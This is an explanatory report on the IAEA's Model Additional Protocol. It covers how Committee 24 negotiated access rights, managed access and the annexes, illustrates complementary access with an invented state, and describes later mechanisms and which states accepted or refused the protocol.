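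Many governments also thought that the Agency already verified nuclear accounts too mechanically, and feared that it would check thousands of new declarations in the same way. Germany suggested random sampling, but the Americans objected that this contradicted the idea of selective access. The Secretariat said that it would seek access if an inspector saw something they did not understand. The committee kept the word "selective", and Article 4 opens with a promise that the Agency will not "mechanistically or systematically" seek to verify what states declare.

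The protocol says the Agency shall not "mechanistically or systematically" seek to verify the information a state declares under Article 2. Nobody defined either word, and some delegations could not see a difference between them. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that the Agency should not treat the new declarations like nuclear accounts, for which it aims to reach a statistically sound finding in every material balance area. That seems right, and it probably doesn't restrict the Agency much, because the Secretariat had said from the start that it did not intend to check everything. If the Secretariat abused its rights, the Board could cut the safeguards budget or give the Director General orders.

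The committee also left "question" and "inconsistency" undefined, which helps the Agency. According to the record, the Secretariat decides whether one exists, after consulting the state where practical. The committee rejected the word "significant", which Brazil had proposed, because a government could have used it to contest every request. Some states tried to delete "completeness" from the clause. Without it, the Agency could have asked whether a declared workshop was as small as the state claimed, but not whether the state had a second, undeclared workshop.

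### Environmental samples

The protocol's broadest right of access covers any location the Agency specifies, but it is mainly a right to take samples. Inspectors may collect air, water, soil, vegetation or surface wipes at the location and in its immediate vicinity. They may look around and measure radiation there only if the sample results don't resolve the question, and they need the state's agreement to use any other method.

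Article 9 covers wide-area sampling, which could reveal a plant that nobody suspects, whereas samples from one location test a suspicion about that location. Inspectors would collect samples from many points across a region to look for traces that can travel from enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Agency may not ask for this until the Board has approved the technique and the procedures and the Agency has consulted the state. After a long debate about when the Agency might use wide-area sampling, the committee adopted Germany's proposal to move it into a separate article. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) still describes the Board's approval as something the Agency would need to obtain.

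### Private property

INFCIRC/153 deals mostly with plants that governments already license and regulate, but the protocol also covers machine shops, university laboratories and, in principle, any private building. A government cannot easily promise foreign inspectors access to places its own officials have no right to enter. Germany told the Board in December 1995 that industry and scientific bodies, many of them under no government control or guidance, planned and paid for much of its nuclear research.

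The Secretariat first proposed that access away from nuclear sites should take account of a state's constitutional obligations on property rights and on "searches and seizures". Algeria and Belgium went further and proposed making the duty to supply information subject to national law, while Germany asked for the constitutional wording to apply to access everywhere. The Secretariat replied that a state could then pass laws to avoid its obligations under the protocol. Australia argued that a state could not sign a treaty and then cite domestic circumstances to avoid complying. Spain answered that parts of the draft were unacceptable because they conflicted with constitutional rules on private property.

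The solution came partly from the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of chemical plants. It requires a state that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to satisfy inspectors in another way. The Secretariat had already used the phrase "every reasonable effort" in a draft clause on information. Germany proposed it for access as well, Britain argued that it could meet the constitutional concerns, and the committee adopted it for both. The final text puts no constitutional limit on a state's duties to supply information and give access, although the preamble refers to respecting "the rights of individuals".

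For information, the phrase "every reasonable effort" applies only to private research on enrichment, reprocessing or certain wastes, and to activities near a nuclear site. States do not have to declare other private research, but they must declare private manufacturing on the Annex I list, and a state that lacks the legal power to collect the facts must pass a law. For access, the phrase applies to every off-site place that does not hold nuclear material, including government laboratories.

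Mexico warned that the wording was vague and might create loopholes. The chairman said it implied a very serious effort, and the United States thought it carried weight in legal language. Both views may be right. The clause excuses a state that is "unable" to give access, so a government that is merely unwilling has no defence. But the Agency would find it hard to tell whether a government had failed to persuade a factory owner or had not tried.

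In the United States, for example, complementary access may take place only after the government has given written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge of the location, according to the text of the law published by CounselStack. The government must give this notice as soon as possible after the IAEA requests access, and may post it at the location if it cannot deliver it.

### Commercial and military secrets

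Under Article 7, a state may ask for managed access, which lets inspectors in under arrangements that protect secrets. It may do so to stop the spread of information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercially sensitive information. The first reason matters because inspectors come from many countries, and the design of a centrifuge plant, for example, could help some of those countries build weapons.

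A company might cover a machine, or keep inspectors away from a control panel while letting them take wipe samples from the floor beneath it. The state may tell the Agency in its declaration where it expects to ask for such arrangements, so that negotiations need not wait until inspectors arrive.

A state can use managed access to influence how inspectors check a location, but the arrangements must not stop the Agency from doing what it needs to do to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared material or activity. Brazil tried to remove the reference to undeclared activity from the draft, but the committee kept it. The protocol also requires the Agency to protect any confidential information it learns, under rules that the Board approves and reviews.

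### A worked example: an undeclared workshop

Arvania, an invented state, has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, an additional protocol and one research reactor. A private workshop 40 kilometres from the reactor makes rotor tubes, the fast-spinning cylinders in which a gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes.

1. Arvania must declare the workshop. Making rotor tubes is on the Annex I list, so the location and scale of the work are due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. It makes no difference that the owner is private or that no uranium has ever entered the building. Under the comprehensive agreement alone, Arvania would have had no nuclear material there to report. It leaves the workshop out.

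2. A foreign report raises a question. Another state with a protocol reports in its quarterly return that it has exported centrifuge parts to a trading company in Arvania. The Agency asks Arvania to confirm the import, and Arvania has 60 days to reply. It confirms delivery to a warehouse. Nothing in its declaration explains why anyone in the country would need such parts, and business records show that the trading company's main customer is the workshop.

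3. The Agency asks for an explanation. Arvania replies that the workshop makes pump housings, which does not account for the parts. If the Agency feared that someone would empty the building in the meantime, it could request access before giving Arvania this opportunity.

4. The Agency requests access. It gives at least 24 hours' written notice, naming the workshop, the reason and the activities it plans. Because Arvania never identified the workshop, the request falls under the rule for "any location specified by the Agency".

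5. Inspectors wipe the benches and collect dust. Clean samples would prove little, because a workshop can make rotor tubes without handling uranium. When the results leave the question open, the inspectors may look around and measure radiation, and a stack of thin, precisely machined cylinders would be hard to pass off as pump housings. If the owner pleads trade secrets, Arvania may ask for managed access, and the inspectors can agree not to see his customer list. They must still be able to find out what the workshop makes.

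6. The Agency reports back. It tells Arvania what it did within 60 days of the visit, and gives the results within 30 days of establishing them.

7. Arvania may refuse. If it claims that it has no power to make the owner open the door, it must offer something else without delay, such as samples from the drains outside or the workshop's order books. If it refuses outright, it breaks the protocol, which has no penalty of its own. The Director General can then call for a special inspection under the base agreement, which, Kerr and Nikitin add, could require the Board's approval. As the North Korean case showed, such a dispute can reach the Security Council without the inspectors ever getting in.

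Oddly, inspectors have less access at the fifth step because Arvania hid the workshop. If Arvania had declared it, inspectors with a question could have looked around and read its production and shipping records on the first visit. Instead, they must begin with samples, and they need Arvania's consent to see the records. The drafters made the rule for unidentified places stricter because it covers every private building in the country. As a result, the Agency has its weakest right of entry at the places a state has hidden most successfully.

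### The broader conclusion

The Agency reports its findings on each state every year. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the Agency can normally conclude that its declared material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has a protocol, the Agency can aim for the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the Agency must find no sign that anyone diverted declared material or that there are undeclared material or activities.

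The IAEA says it weighs all the information it has about the state, including the samples from complementary access. It compares the expanded declaration with inspection results, other countries' export reports and satellite images, and looks for inconsistencies. It drew the broader conclusion for nine states for 2001. While the workshop question remained open, Arvania could not expect that conclusion, even if the accounts at its reactor balanced exactly.

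The broader conclusion is a judgement, since no number of visits can prove that a country has no hidden workshop. Material accountancy gives inspectors a figure to assess, but they have no such figure when deciding whether anything is undeclared, so their conclusion depends on how much the Agency could see and how thoroughly it looked.

It still lets the Agency reduce routine inspections. A state that wanted to make a bomb from used reactor fuel would need a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. If the Agency is confident that the state has no hidden plant, the theft of some fuel is a less immediate danger, and inspectors need not check the fuel as often. The IAEA uses the term "integrated safeguards" for the best combination of the old accountancy and the new measures that its resources allow. The savings should be largest at ordinary reactors and smaller where a state handles separated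 plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are much closer to weapons use. INFCIRC/153 already calls for the Agency to concentrate on such material.

A later Secretariat document, IAEA (2014), describes the same approach as focusing on technical objectives "instead of mechanistically carrying out safeguards activities", so that the Agency does no more than effective safeguards require. This is close to what many governments had asked for in Committee 24, but it also makes mistakes more serious. If the Agency wrongly concluded that a state had no hidden reprocessing plant, it would check that state's used fuel less often when frequent checks were most needed.

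## Can the Agency's powers grow after a state has signed?

By June 2025, 144 states had additional protocols in force, and asking each of them to ratify a new text whenever nuclear technology changed would take decades. Four kinds of change don't require ratification. The Board can amend the protocol's annexes. The Agency and a state can rewrite the subsidiary arrangements, the technical papers attached to a safeguards agreement. A state with very little nuclear material can accept a stricter version of its exemption by letter. And the Secretariat can change how it plans inspections.

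### Amending the annexes

Annex I lists the 15 manufacturing and construction activities that a state must declare, and Annex II lists the equipment and materials whose export it must report. Article 16.b lets the Board amend either list on the advice of a group of experts open to any member state. Every state with a protocol must then apply the change within four months, without a vote in its parliament or in the General Conference.

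Rosenthal and colleagues describe how Committee 24 reached this rule. Under the first draft, the Secretariat would identify new items, which would take effect as soon as the Board approved them. A later version required a two-thirds majority on the Board. Spain, supported by Mexico, objected that it did not always have a seat on the Board and that parliaments might dislike decisions by a body in which their country had no voice. Spain, Brazil and Turkey wanted the General Conference to confirm each change. Egypt, Syria and the Czech Republic wanted each state to approve amendments for itself, and Finland suggested giving states 90 days to enter a reservation.

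The Secretariat replied that technical agreements increasingly allowed changes without every party's consent. Germany had proposed in a working paper that each state approve changes individually, but warned that this would be cumbersome and would leave states with different lists. Belgium refused to accept a list that the Board alone could change, but proposed the expert group as a compromise. Spain and Japan still wanted the General Conference to confirm the result, but the committee left out this step. It also dropped the requirement for a two-thirds majority, so the Board's normal voting rules apply. If all 35 Board members voted, 18 governments could in theory add to the reporting duties of 144 states.

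The Board approved the model in 1997 and had never used this power by 2022, according to *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* by Noah Mayhew, a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Mayhew led a study of what the lists had missed. His full report, *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), draws on a review of 38 technologies and presents 12 as case studies.

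| Technology | Annex | What the list misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-driven systems | I | Machines whose neutrons could produce nuclear material |
| Breeding blankets | I | The manufacture of layers that absorb a reactor's neutrons to breed new material |
| Tritium extraction | I | The recovery of a hydrogen isotope used in boosted nuclear weapons |
| Heavy water upgrading systems | II | Equipment for upgrading heavy water, although the list covers equipment for producing it |
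| Fuel fabrication equipment | II | Details of the machines that make reactor fuel |
| Uranium tetrachloride conversion | II | Systems that make the feed for electromagnetic separation |
| Electrorefiners | II | Equipment for newer ways of reprocessing used fuel |
| Neutron measurement systems | II | Instruments that control the reprocessing of used fuel |
| Ammonia converters | II | One component of a common heavy water process |
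| Primary coolant pumps | II | Gas circulators, and pumps built to newer standards |
| Special shut-off and control valves | II | Valves that regulate uranium gas in centrifuge plants |
| Zero energy reactors | II | Small reactors that make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year |

Some of these gaps are old. Iraq had worked mostly on electromagnetic separation, yet a state need not report exporting the systems that produce feed material for it. In Committee 24, Australia, Austria, Algeria and New Zealand wanted tritium on the list, but Japan argued that a country cannot build a hydrogen bomb without first building an atomic bomb, which the stronger safeguards were meant to prevent. The committee left out tritium, beryllium and boron-10, and its chairman encouraged states to report on them voluntarily.

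Other gaps have opened since. The committee copied Annex II from the October 1995 version of a list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. The annex's entry on coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has since changed, so an exporter might read it as excluding a modern pump. Mayhew adds that an expert group might also remove items. Nuclear-grade graphite, for example, has become much easier to obtain, and reports about it may no longer help the Agency.

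Mayhew gives several reasons why the Board has not acted. It has to set up the group before anyone can give it advice, and governments may not want to start without knowing what the Secretariat needs. Some might mistake the annexes for export controls, although Annex II only requires states to report their exports, not to restrict them. Others might wrongly assume that Annex II has to follow the suppliers' list. Officials in national capitals would probably have to clear any recommendations before Board members accepted them. Mayhew also worries that the longer the clause goes unused, the more political its first use will look, and he suggests regular reviews that need not lead to any change.

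The Board does not appear to have set up an expert group since he wrote. The clause may be too strong for governments to want it used. A government that loses a vote on the annexes cannot opt out of the result, so its safest course is to stop the process from starting. The group would also be open to states without a protocol, whose experts could help decide what protocol states must report.

### Early notice of new plants

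Code 3.1 of a state's subsidiary arrangements sets the deadline for sending the Agency the design of a new nuclear plant. Inspectors use the design to decide where to measure material, and they can visit during construction to check that the building matches it.

The original clause asked for design information "normally not later than 180 days" before the plant was due to receive nuclear material, so a state could build an enrichment plant before it had to tell the Agency. The Board changed the rule in 1992, after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered. Under the modified code, a state must send design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first, and add detail as the project develops.

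Requiring design information earlier did not mean amending any safeguards agreement, because INFCIRC/153 leaves such deadlines to the subsidiary arrangements, which the Agency and a state may change by agreement. The Secretariat's legal review for Committee 24 therefore listed early design information among the measures covered by existing authority. But each state still had to agree. Iran did so in February 2003, the last state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities to accept the change.

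In March 2007, after the Security Council had tightened sanctions, Iran told the Agency that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the 180-day rule. Iran later argued that its parliament had never ratified the change. The Agency replied that neither side could change the arrangements alone and that the safeguards agreement contained no mechanism for suspending them. The Secretariat had applied similar reasoning to the Agency's own powers in 1995, when it advised that the Board could not reinterpret safeguards agreements without the states concerned. The Agency has the stronger argument, because Iran had accepted the new text in the way its agreement provides.

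The Agency won the argument but did not get the information. In September 2009 Iran disclosed an unfinished enrichment plant near Qom, now known as Fordow, and maintained that it had given more notice than the old rule required. Iran applied the modified code again under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers and stopped on 23 February 2021.

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran's atomic energy organisation announced in June 2023 that it had chosen sites for new power reactors and a research reactor, and later announced the start of work on a group of power plants called Iran Hormoz. The Agency has received no early design information for any of the new reactors, and has reminded Iran many times that the modified code is a legal obligation. The dispute is now a small part of a wider case that the IAEA took to the Security Council in 2026, according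 to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

Iran is the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply the code. The revision has therefore worked well if judged by the number of states applying it, but Iran is also where early notice would have been most useful.

### The small quantities protocol

Most countries have no reactor and hardly any nuclear material. In 1974 the Agency standardised a small quantities protocol for them, a short text that suspends much of a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It is separate from the additional protocol, and a state may have both.

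The original version suspended both the state's duty to send an initial report of all its nuclear material and the Agency's right to carry out verification there. A state qualified because it had little material, but the Agency could not check that this was true or notice if it stopped being true.

In September 2005 the Board called the small quantities protocol a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised version. The revised protocol restores the initial report and the right to inspect, and it requires a state to tell the Agency when it decides to build a nuclear plant. The Board also stopped offering the exemption to any state that has a plant or plans one.

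The Board could change the standard text, but not the protocols that states had already concluded. It therefore authorised the Director General to exchange letters with each government. A single exchange brings the new text into force for that state, although some governments may need domestic approval before they reply.

By 30 June 2025, 86 states had the revised text of the small quantities protocol and 13 still had the old one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). That is slow for a change that requires almost nothing of most of these countries, but it compares well with the 1999 Statute amendment, which has only 70 acceptances and still needs more. Saudi Arabia, which had been building a research reactor, gave up its small quantities protocol altogether in 2024. Bolivia did the same, and Fiji and Sierra Leone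 were among the states that accepted the new text that year.

The Agency can't compel the remaining states to replace the old text, but it has stopped drawing the yearly conclusion about them that it draws for other states. It says it can no longer do so because the old text gives it too little basis for a conclusion and so much time has passed since 2005. For 2024 the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 were the states that still had the old text at the end of that year.

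By June 2026, more than 20 years after the Board's decision, some states had still not updated or cancelled their protocols. The European Union urged them to do so in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), and the Australian mission made the same appeal in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). Most of these states probably have no nuclear ambitions and little official time to spend on the matter, and their delay is easier for the Agency to tolerate than Iran's.

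### Planning inspections for a whole state

The Secretariat can also change how it uses the powers it already has. It used to plan inspections largely by type of plant, so similar reactors received similar visits wherever they were. Under the state-level concept, it looks at a country's nuclear activities as a whole and decides where inspectors can learn most.

Under the IAEA's present procedure, a group of safeguards staff works out each technically plausible path by which a state could obtain enough material for a bomb. For Arvania, the invented country in the previous section, one path might be to irradiate undeclared uranium in the research reactor and separate the plutonium in a hidden laboratory. Another might be to enrich uranium in a secret centrifuge plant. The group then estimates how long each path would take and classes it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to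 five years) or long term (more than five years).

Short paths and those that involve separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium receive the most attention. The group sets targets for detecting each step, chooses inspections and other checks that the state's agreement allows, and decides how often to use them. A hidden plant has no accounts to inspect, so the Agency relies on complementary access and analysis at headquarters to detect one. Several levels of managers review the plan, and the head of the safeguards department approves it. The Agency consults the state about the plan, but the state cannot veto it.

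At the General Conference in September 2012, Russia and several other members asked who had authorised the Secretariat to change the safeguards system, since the Board had never approved the state-level concept. They feared that staff judgement would replace uniform criteria and that the Agency might treat countries differently for political reasons. They also objected to its use of information from other governments, which might come from intelligence services with their own aims. Some states without an additional protocol suspected that the Agency would use the concept to get some of the protocol's powers anyway.

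The Director General reported to the Board in August 2013, but the critics wanted more detail. A year later, after long consultations, the Secretariat issued a much fuller supplementary document, promising that the concept would not give the Agency or any state new rights or obligations, or change the interpretation of existing ones. Differences in how the Agency treated states would depend on objective factors, such as the type of safeguards agreement and the state's nuclear capabilities. The Agency would check the credibility of outside information before relying on it and would raise inconsistencies with the state concerned. The Board took note of the document that September, and the General Conference has since welcomed its clarifications.

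The promise about legal rights was sound, because a plan drawn up in Vienna cannot give inspectors access that a state's agreement does not allow. The worry about judgement had more substance, and the Secretariat kept working on it. In 2019 it began a project to make the analysis more consistent across states. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, helped it define a model undeclared plant with standard processing times, so that staff would not have to guess them separately for each country.

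By June 2025 the Secretariat had used the refined method for 45 states, all of which had an additional protocol and the broader conclusion. The expected number of yearly field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them and rose slightly for a few. States without the broader conclusion are next. The method could prove more contentious for them, because the Agency has more questions to settle and some of these states have no additional protocol.

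### How the four routes compare

| Route | Who must consent | How fast it takes effect | Resistance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the annexes | The Board, on the advice of an expert group | Within four months, for every state with a protocol | The Board had never tried it by 2022 |
| Modified Code 3.1 | Each state, by changing its subsidiary arrangements | As each state agrees, which took Iran 11 years | Iran stopped applying it in 2007 and again in 2021 |
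| Revised small quantities protocol | Each state, by exchange of letters | As each state replies, with 13 outstanding after almost 20 years | Mostly delay |
| State-level concept | No state individually | As the Secretariat completes each plan | Russia and others objected in 2012–14 |

In theory, amending the annexes is the quickest way to change the rules for everyone, but governments have not used it. Nearly all the states concerned accepted the two changes that needed each state's agreement, because the Secretariat could start with willing governments and then try to persuade the rest. The additional protocol spread the same way.

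None of the four mechanisms gives inspectors a right to enter a new kind of place. Amending the annexes can lengthen a list, Code 3.1 moved a deadline, the revised small quantities protocol restored ordinary duties that the old one had suspended, and the state-level concept redistributes the Agency's effort. A larger expansion would need new consent from states, and the only attempt since 1997 to prepare one failed.

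In February 2004 US President George W. Bush proposed a special committee of the Board to strengthen safeguards further. The Board set up the committee, known as Committee 25, in June 2005 for two years. It closed in 2007 without agreeing on any recommendations. Mayhew attributes this partly to the committee having been a political project from the start. Committee 24 had begun with a nearly complete draft soon after the shock of Iraq, while Committee 25 met during a bitter dispute over Iran and had no comparable text to work from. For this reason, Mayhew wants technical experts to handle any review of the annexes, but only the Board can convene them, and its members are governments.

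## Which states accepted the protocol, which refused, and why?

Australia brought the first additional protocol into force in December 1997, seven months after the Board approved the model text. By June 2026, 146 states had one: 140 with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the five nuclear-weapon states and India. More than two-thirds of them had joined by the end of 2010, and no more than two have joined in any year since 2017.

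| Date | Protocols in force |
|---|---|
| End of 1997 | 1 |
| End of 2000 | 18 |
| End of 2004 | 62 |
| End of 2010 | 104 |
| End of 2019 | 136 |
| End of 2024 | 143 |
| June 2026 | 146 |

The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* lists the dates for each state up to the end of 2024. For eleven countries that later joined the European Union, including Poland and Hungary, it shows only when they moved to the Union's protocol. The table instead counts them from their own earlier protocols.

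The sharp rise in 2004 came mainly from Europe. The fifteen states then in the European Union had agreed to start together, so they all had to wait for the slowest national procedure. Their protocols took effect on 30 April 2004, almost six years after the Board approved them.

The broader conclusion, the Agency's finding that all of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, takes much longer. For 2023 the Agency drew it for 74 of the 136 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The count was 75 of 137 for 2024 and 75 of 138 for 2025, when the European Union noted that the Agency was still evaluating the other 63. Lesotho first received the conclusion for 2023 and Morocco for 2024, each about 13 years after its protocol took effect. States can also lose it. The Agency again could not draw it for Ukraine in 2025 because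 the war keeps inspectors from some of the material Ukraine had declared.

### The states still outside

At the end of June 2025, 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force. All but Israel and Pakistan had comprehensive agreements. Few of the 47 have taken a stand against the protocol. At the end of 2024, 14 of the states with only a comprehensive agreement also still had the outdated small quantities protocol, which suggests that their governments had not got round to updating it or bringing the Additional Protocol into force.

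Twelve states had signed a protocol by then without bringing it into force. Malaysia, Tunisia and Belarus signed in 2005, and Belarus has since started up a nuclear power station. Guinea signed in 2011 but brought its protocol into force only in 2026. The next section covers Iran, which signed in 2003 and later applied its protocol for five years without ratifying it.

A few states with substantial nuclear programmes or plans had never submitted a protocol text to the Board, most importantly Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

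### The bargain with the nuclear-weapon states

The Secretariat wrote its first three drafts only for states with comprehensive agreements, which made technical sense because a state that openly has nuclear weapons has little reason to hide a programme to make them. But since the 1960s, governments without nuclear weapons had resented being the only ones under inspection. They now faced visits to machine shops and research laboratories as well as reactors, while their competitors in the United States, Britain and France would be exempt.

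The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* describes the positions in Committee 24. Egypt wanted the protocol to apply to every state, in a "universal and non-discriminatory manner". India wanted it to apply only to states with comprehensive agreements. Spain suggested that states without such agreements should each choose the provisions relevant to them. Spain reasoned that the Agency could find hidden work in a country like Iraq only if the countries that sold it equipment reported the sales, and some of those countries had nuclear weapons.

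Much of the argument was about the protocol's title. In October 1996 most delegations wanted it to cover safeguards agreements of any type, while the nuclear-weapon states sided with India in opposing this. By January 1997 most of the five nuclear-weapon states had decided to accept some of the measures, and Russia and Britain dropped their objection. Only Cuba, India and Pakistan still had reservations. The committee's chairman opened the January session by saying that whether the nuclear-weapon states accepted the protocol would affect whether countries such as Germany and Japan did.

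Belgium proposed the solution, a foreword that treated the groups of states separately. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements would have to accept the whole text. Under Belgium's draft, the nuclear-weapon states "shall identify" the measures they could apply without breaching Article I of the NPT, which forbids them to help others acquire nuclear weapons. China opposed the idea, and Brazil disliked letting any state choose which measures to accept.

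The final foreword is gentler. It asks the Director General, not the nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate protocols containing the measures that each of those states "has identified" as useful. A state that identified none would have broken no rule. The other governments therefore wanted promises before they agreed to the text, and the five nuclear-weapon states made them at the May 1997 Board meeting that approved the model. According to the Brookhaven history, it is "safe to say" that there would have been no consensus otherwise.

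### What the five accepted

The United States made the widest offer, promising to accept every provision except where this would give the Agency access to activities of direct national security significance. The other four promised less, and their protocols mainly cover their work with, and sales to, countries without nuclear weapons.

| State | Signed | In force | What the protocol covers |
|---|---|---|---|
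| China | December 1998 | March 2002 | Mainly reports on nuclear cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states and exports to them, without complementary access |
| France | September 1998 | April 2004 | Mainly measures connected with non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Russia | March 2000 | October 2007 | Mainly measures connected with non-nuclear-weapon states |
| United States | June 1998 | January 2009 | The whole model, with a national-security exclusion |
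| Britain | June 2018, replacing an earlier protocol | December 2020 | Mainly measures connected with non-nuclear-weapon states |
| India | May 2009 | July 2014 | Reports on exports, and rules on visas, communications and confidentiality, without complementary access |

NTI (2021) describes all six protocols as varying significantly from the model. The American protocol differs mostly through a single large exception. Under the model, managed access must still let inspectors answer their question, but the American exception removes the whole activity from the protocol, along with any place or information connected with it, and the United States decides what qualifies. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements may not include such a clause in their protocols.

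China's protocol was the first of the five nuclear-weapon states' protocols to take effect, probably because little in it required new law or affected Chinese industry. The American protocol took more than ten years. The Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed the law to implement it in 2006, and it came into force in January 2009. By then more than 80 states without nuclear weapons, though fewer than half of those in the NPT, had brought protocols into force without waiting for the United States to do the same. They included Japan, whose protocol took effect in December 1999.

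Even with a full American protocol, the Agency learns little about whether anyone is secretly building a bomb, because the United States may lawfully have as much undeclared nuclear material as it likes. The protocol is mainly useful for its export reports, which help inspectors check other countries, and for the reassurance that American companies carry some of the same burden as German and Japanese ones. China's reports also help inspectors check other countries, but they provide hardly any of that reassurance.

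### India's protocol

Despite its objections in Committee 24, India later adopted a protocol of its own. In 2005 it agreed with the United States to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards and accept an additional protocol for them. In return it wanted access to foreign reactors and fuel, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group had denied it. The group granted India an exemption in September 2008, and the Board approved the protocol the following March.

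India's additional protocol does little beyond requiring India to report its exports of nuclear equipment and giving inspectors longer visas and secure communications. Inspectors gain no new places to visit, because complementary access exists to find material that a state should have declared, and India has no duty to declare anything it keeps off its list. The agreement still allowed the suppliers to say that India had an additional protocol, and it gave the Agency some useful trade data.

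### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil objects partly on principle. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy rules out accepting additions to the NPT that extend the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states have made progress on their own disarmament. Many governments share this complaint, but most of them have not refused the protocol over it. Of the six members of the New Agenda Coalition, which presses the nuclear powers to disarm, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa have protocols in force, while Brazil and Egypt do not.

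Brazil and Argentina also argue that they already have something better. In 1991, after years of rivalry in which each suspected the other of wanting a bomb, they founded a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to check nuclear material in Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to do the same in Brazil. The IAEA applies safeguards alongside it under an agreement with the agency and both countries. Neighbours with a history of mistrust probably do watch each other closely, but the joint agency's task is to account for nuclear material. It has no general right to enter a workshop that holds none, and the protocol was meant to fill that gap.

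Brazil's third concern is secrecy. Its navy developed the country's centrifuges, and in 2004 Brazil kept the machines at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels when inspectors came. Brazil and the IAEA agreed on a compromise later that year. Managed access should address most of this concern, as Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all have centrifuge plants and full protocols. Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine is harder to accommodate because the research and workshops behind it belong to the armed forces.

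Argentina has been less vocal than Brazil but has generally taken the same position. The two countries share one safeguards agreement, so a protocol for Argentina alone would disrupt the system they built together.

### Egypt and the Israeli question

Egypt joined the NPT fully in 1981, while Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, stayed out. Egypt says it will not take on further obligations while Israel has not accepted even the basic ones. Under the protocol's foreword, Israel could choose which of the measures to accept, if any. Signing would therefore widen the gap between the two countries' obligations, which Egypt has spent decades trying to close. Egypt's proposal for a universal protocol in Committee 24 came from the same grievance.

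Other Arab governments have the same complaint about Israel but signed anyway. Jordan, which borders Israel, brought its protocol into force in July 1998, among the first in the world. Kuwait, Libya, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Morocco and Iraq followed between 2003 and 2012. Egypt wants to lead on this issue more than most of them do, and refusing the protocol is one of its few ways to put pressure on Israel's allies. It may also see no reason to accept the protocol without getting anything in return, since Russia is building it four power reactors without insisting on one.

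Governments' positions in Committee 24 were a poor guide to whether they later accepted the protocol. Cuba had reservations about the title until the end of the negotiations, yet it had a protocol in force by June 2004, less than two years after joining the NPT. Spain and Mexico, which fought over private property and the power to amend the annexes, also have protocols in force. Algeria had wanted national law to limit the duty to supply information. The Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

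### What persuaded the others

Trade has been the strongest inducement when suppliers were willing to use it. The United Arab Emirates signed in April 2009, about a month after the Board approved its text, while negotiating with the United States over nuclear power. Their agreement that year made an additional protocol a condition of supply and barred the Emirates from enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel on their territory. India's protocol came out of a similar exchange. Australia, a major uranium exporter, also asks its customers to have one.

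Suppliers have been less firm with countries they did not want to offend. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members should sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to states with a protocol in force, but it allowed an alternative for states that apply suitable safeguards together with a regional accounting body, as Brazil and Argentina do. Customers who dislike one supplier's terms can also go to another, as Egypt did when it bought Russian reactors.

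Accepting the protocol became part of joining the European Union. New members took over the Union's protocol when they joined, and several had already signed their own as candidates. Elsewhere, domestic political change mattered. South Africa, Libya and Iraq, which had all once pursued nuclear weapons, brought protocols into force in 2002, 2006 and 2012 respectively. For each government, a protocol was a convenient way to show that its weapons programme was over.

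States with large nuclear industries could also hope for fewer routine inspections. Japan has received the broader conclusion every year since 2004, according to its statement to the Board on the 2025 safeguards report (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2026). A country with no reactor does not gain this benefit because inspectors rarely visit it anyway.

For such countries the obstacle is usually a shortage of lawyers and officials. Since 2000, the IAEA has followed a plan of action that offers them help with drafting laws and running a national system. In the year to June 2025, it visited Sierra Leone and took part in events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands. Guinea brought its protocol into force the next year, but the other four had not done so by June 2026, so progress is slow. Japan runs the AP Friends Group to promote the protocol and works with its neighbours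 through the Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network. Such efforts surely help a little, but it's hard to find a country that dropped a serious objection because other countries asked.

These incentives have little effect on Brazil or Egypt. Brazil can enrich its own uranium, Egypt already has a nuclear supplier, and neither country lacks legal staff.

### Voluntary, or the expected standard?

Governments that favour the protocol increasingly describe it as the normal level of inspection. The European Union told the Board in June 2026 that a comprehensive agreement and a protocol together "represent the current verification standard under the NPT". Japan said the same, arguing that an overwhelming majority of states now have both and that without a protocol the Agency can't give credible assurance that a country has no undeclared material. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have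 Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 73 per cent of non-nuclear-armed states had both at the end of 2024, and calls the combination the "gold standard".

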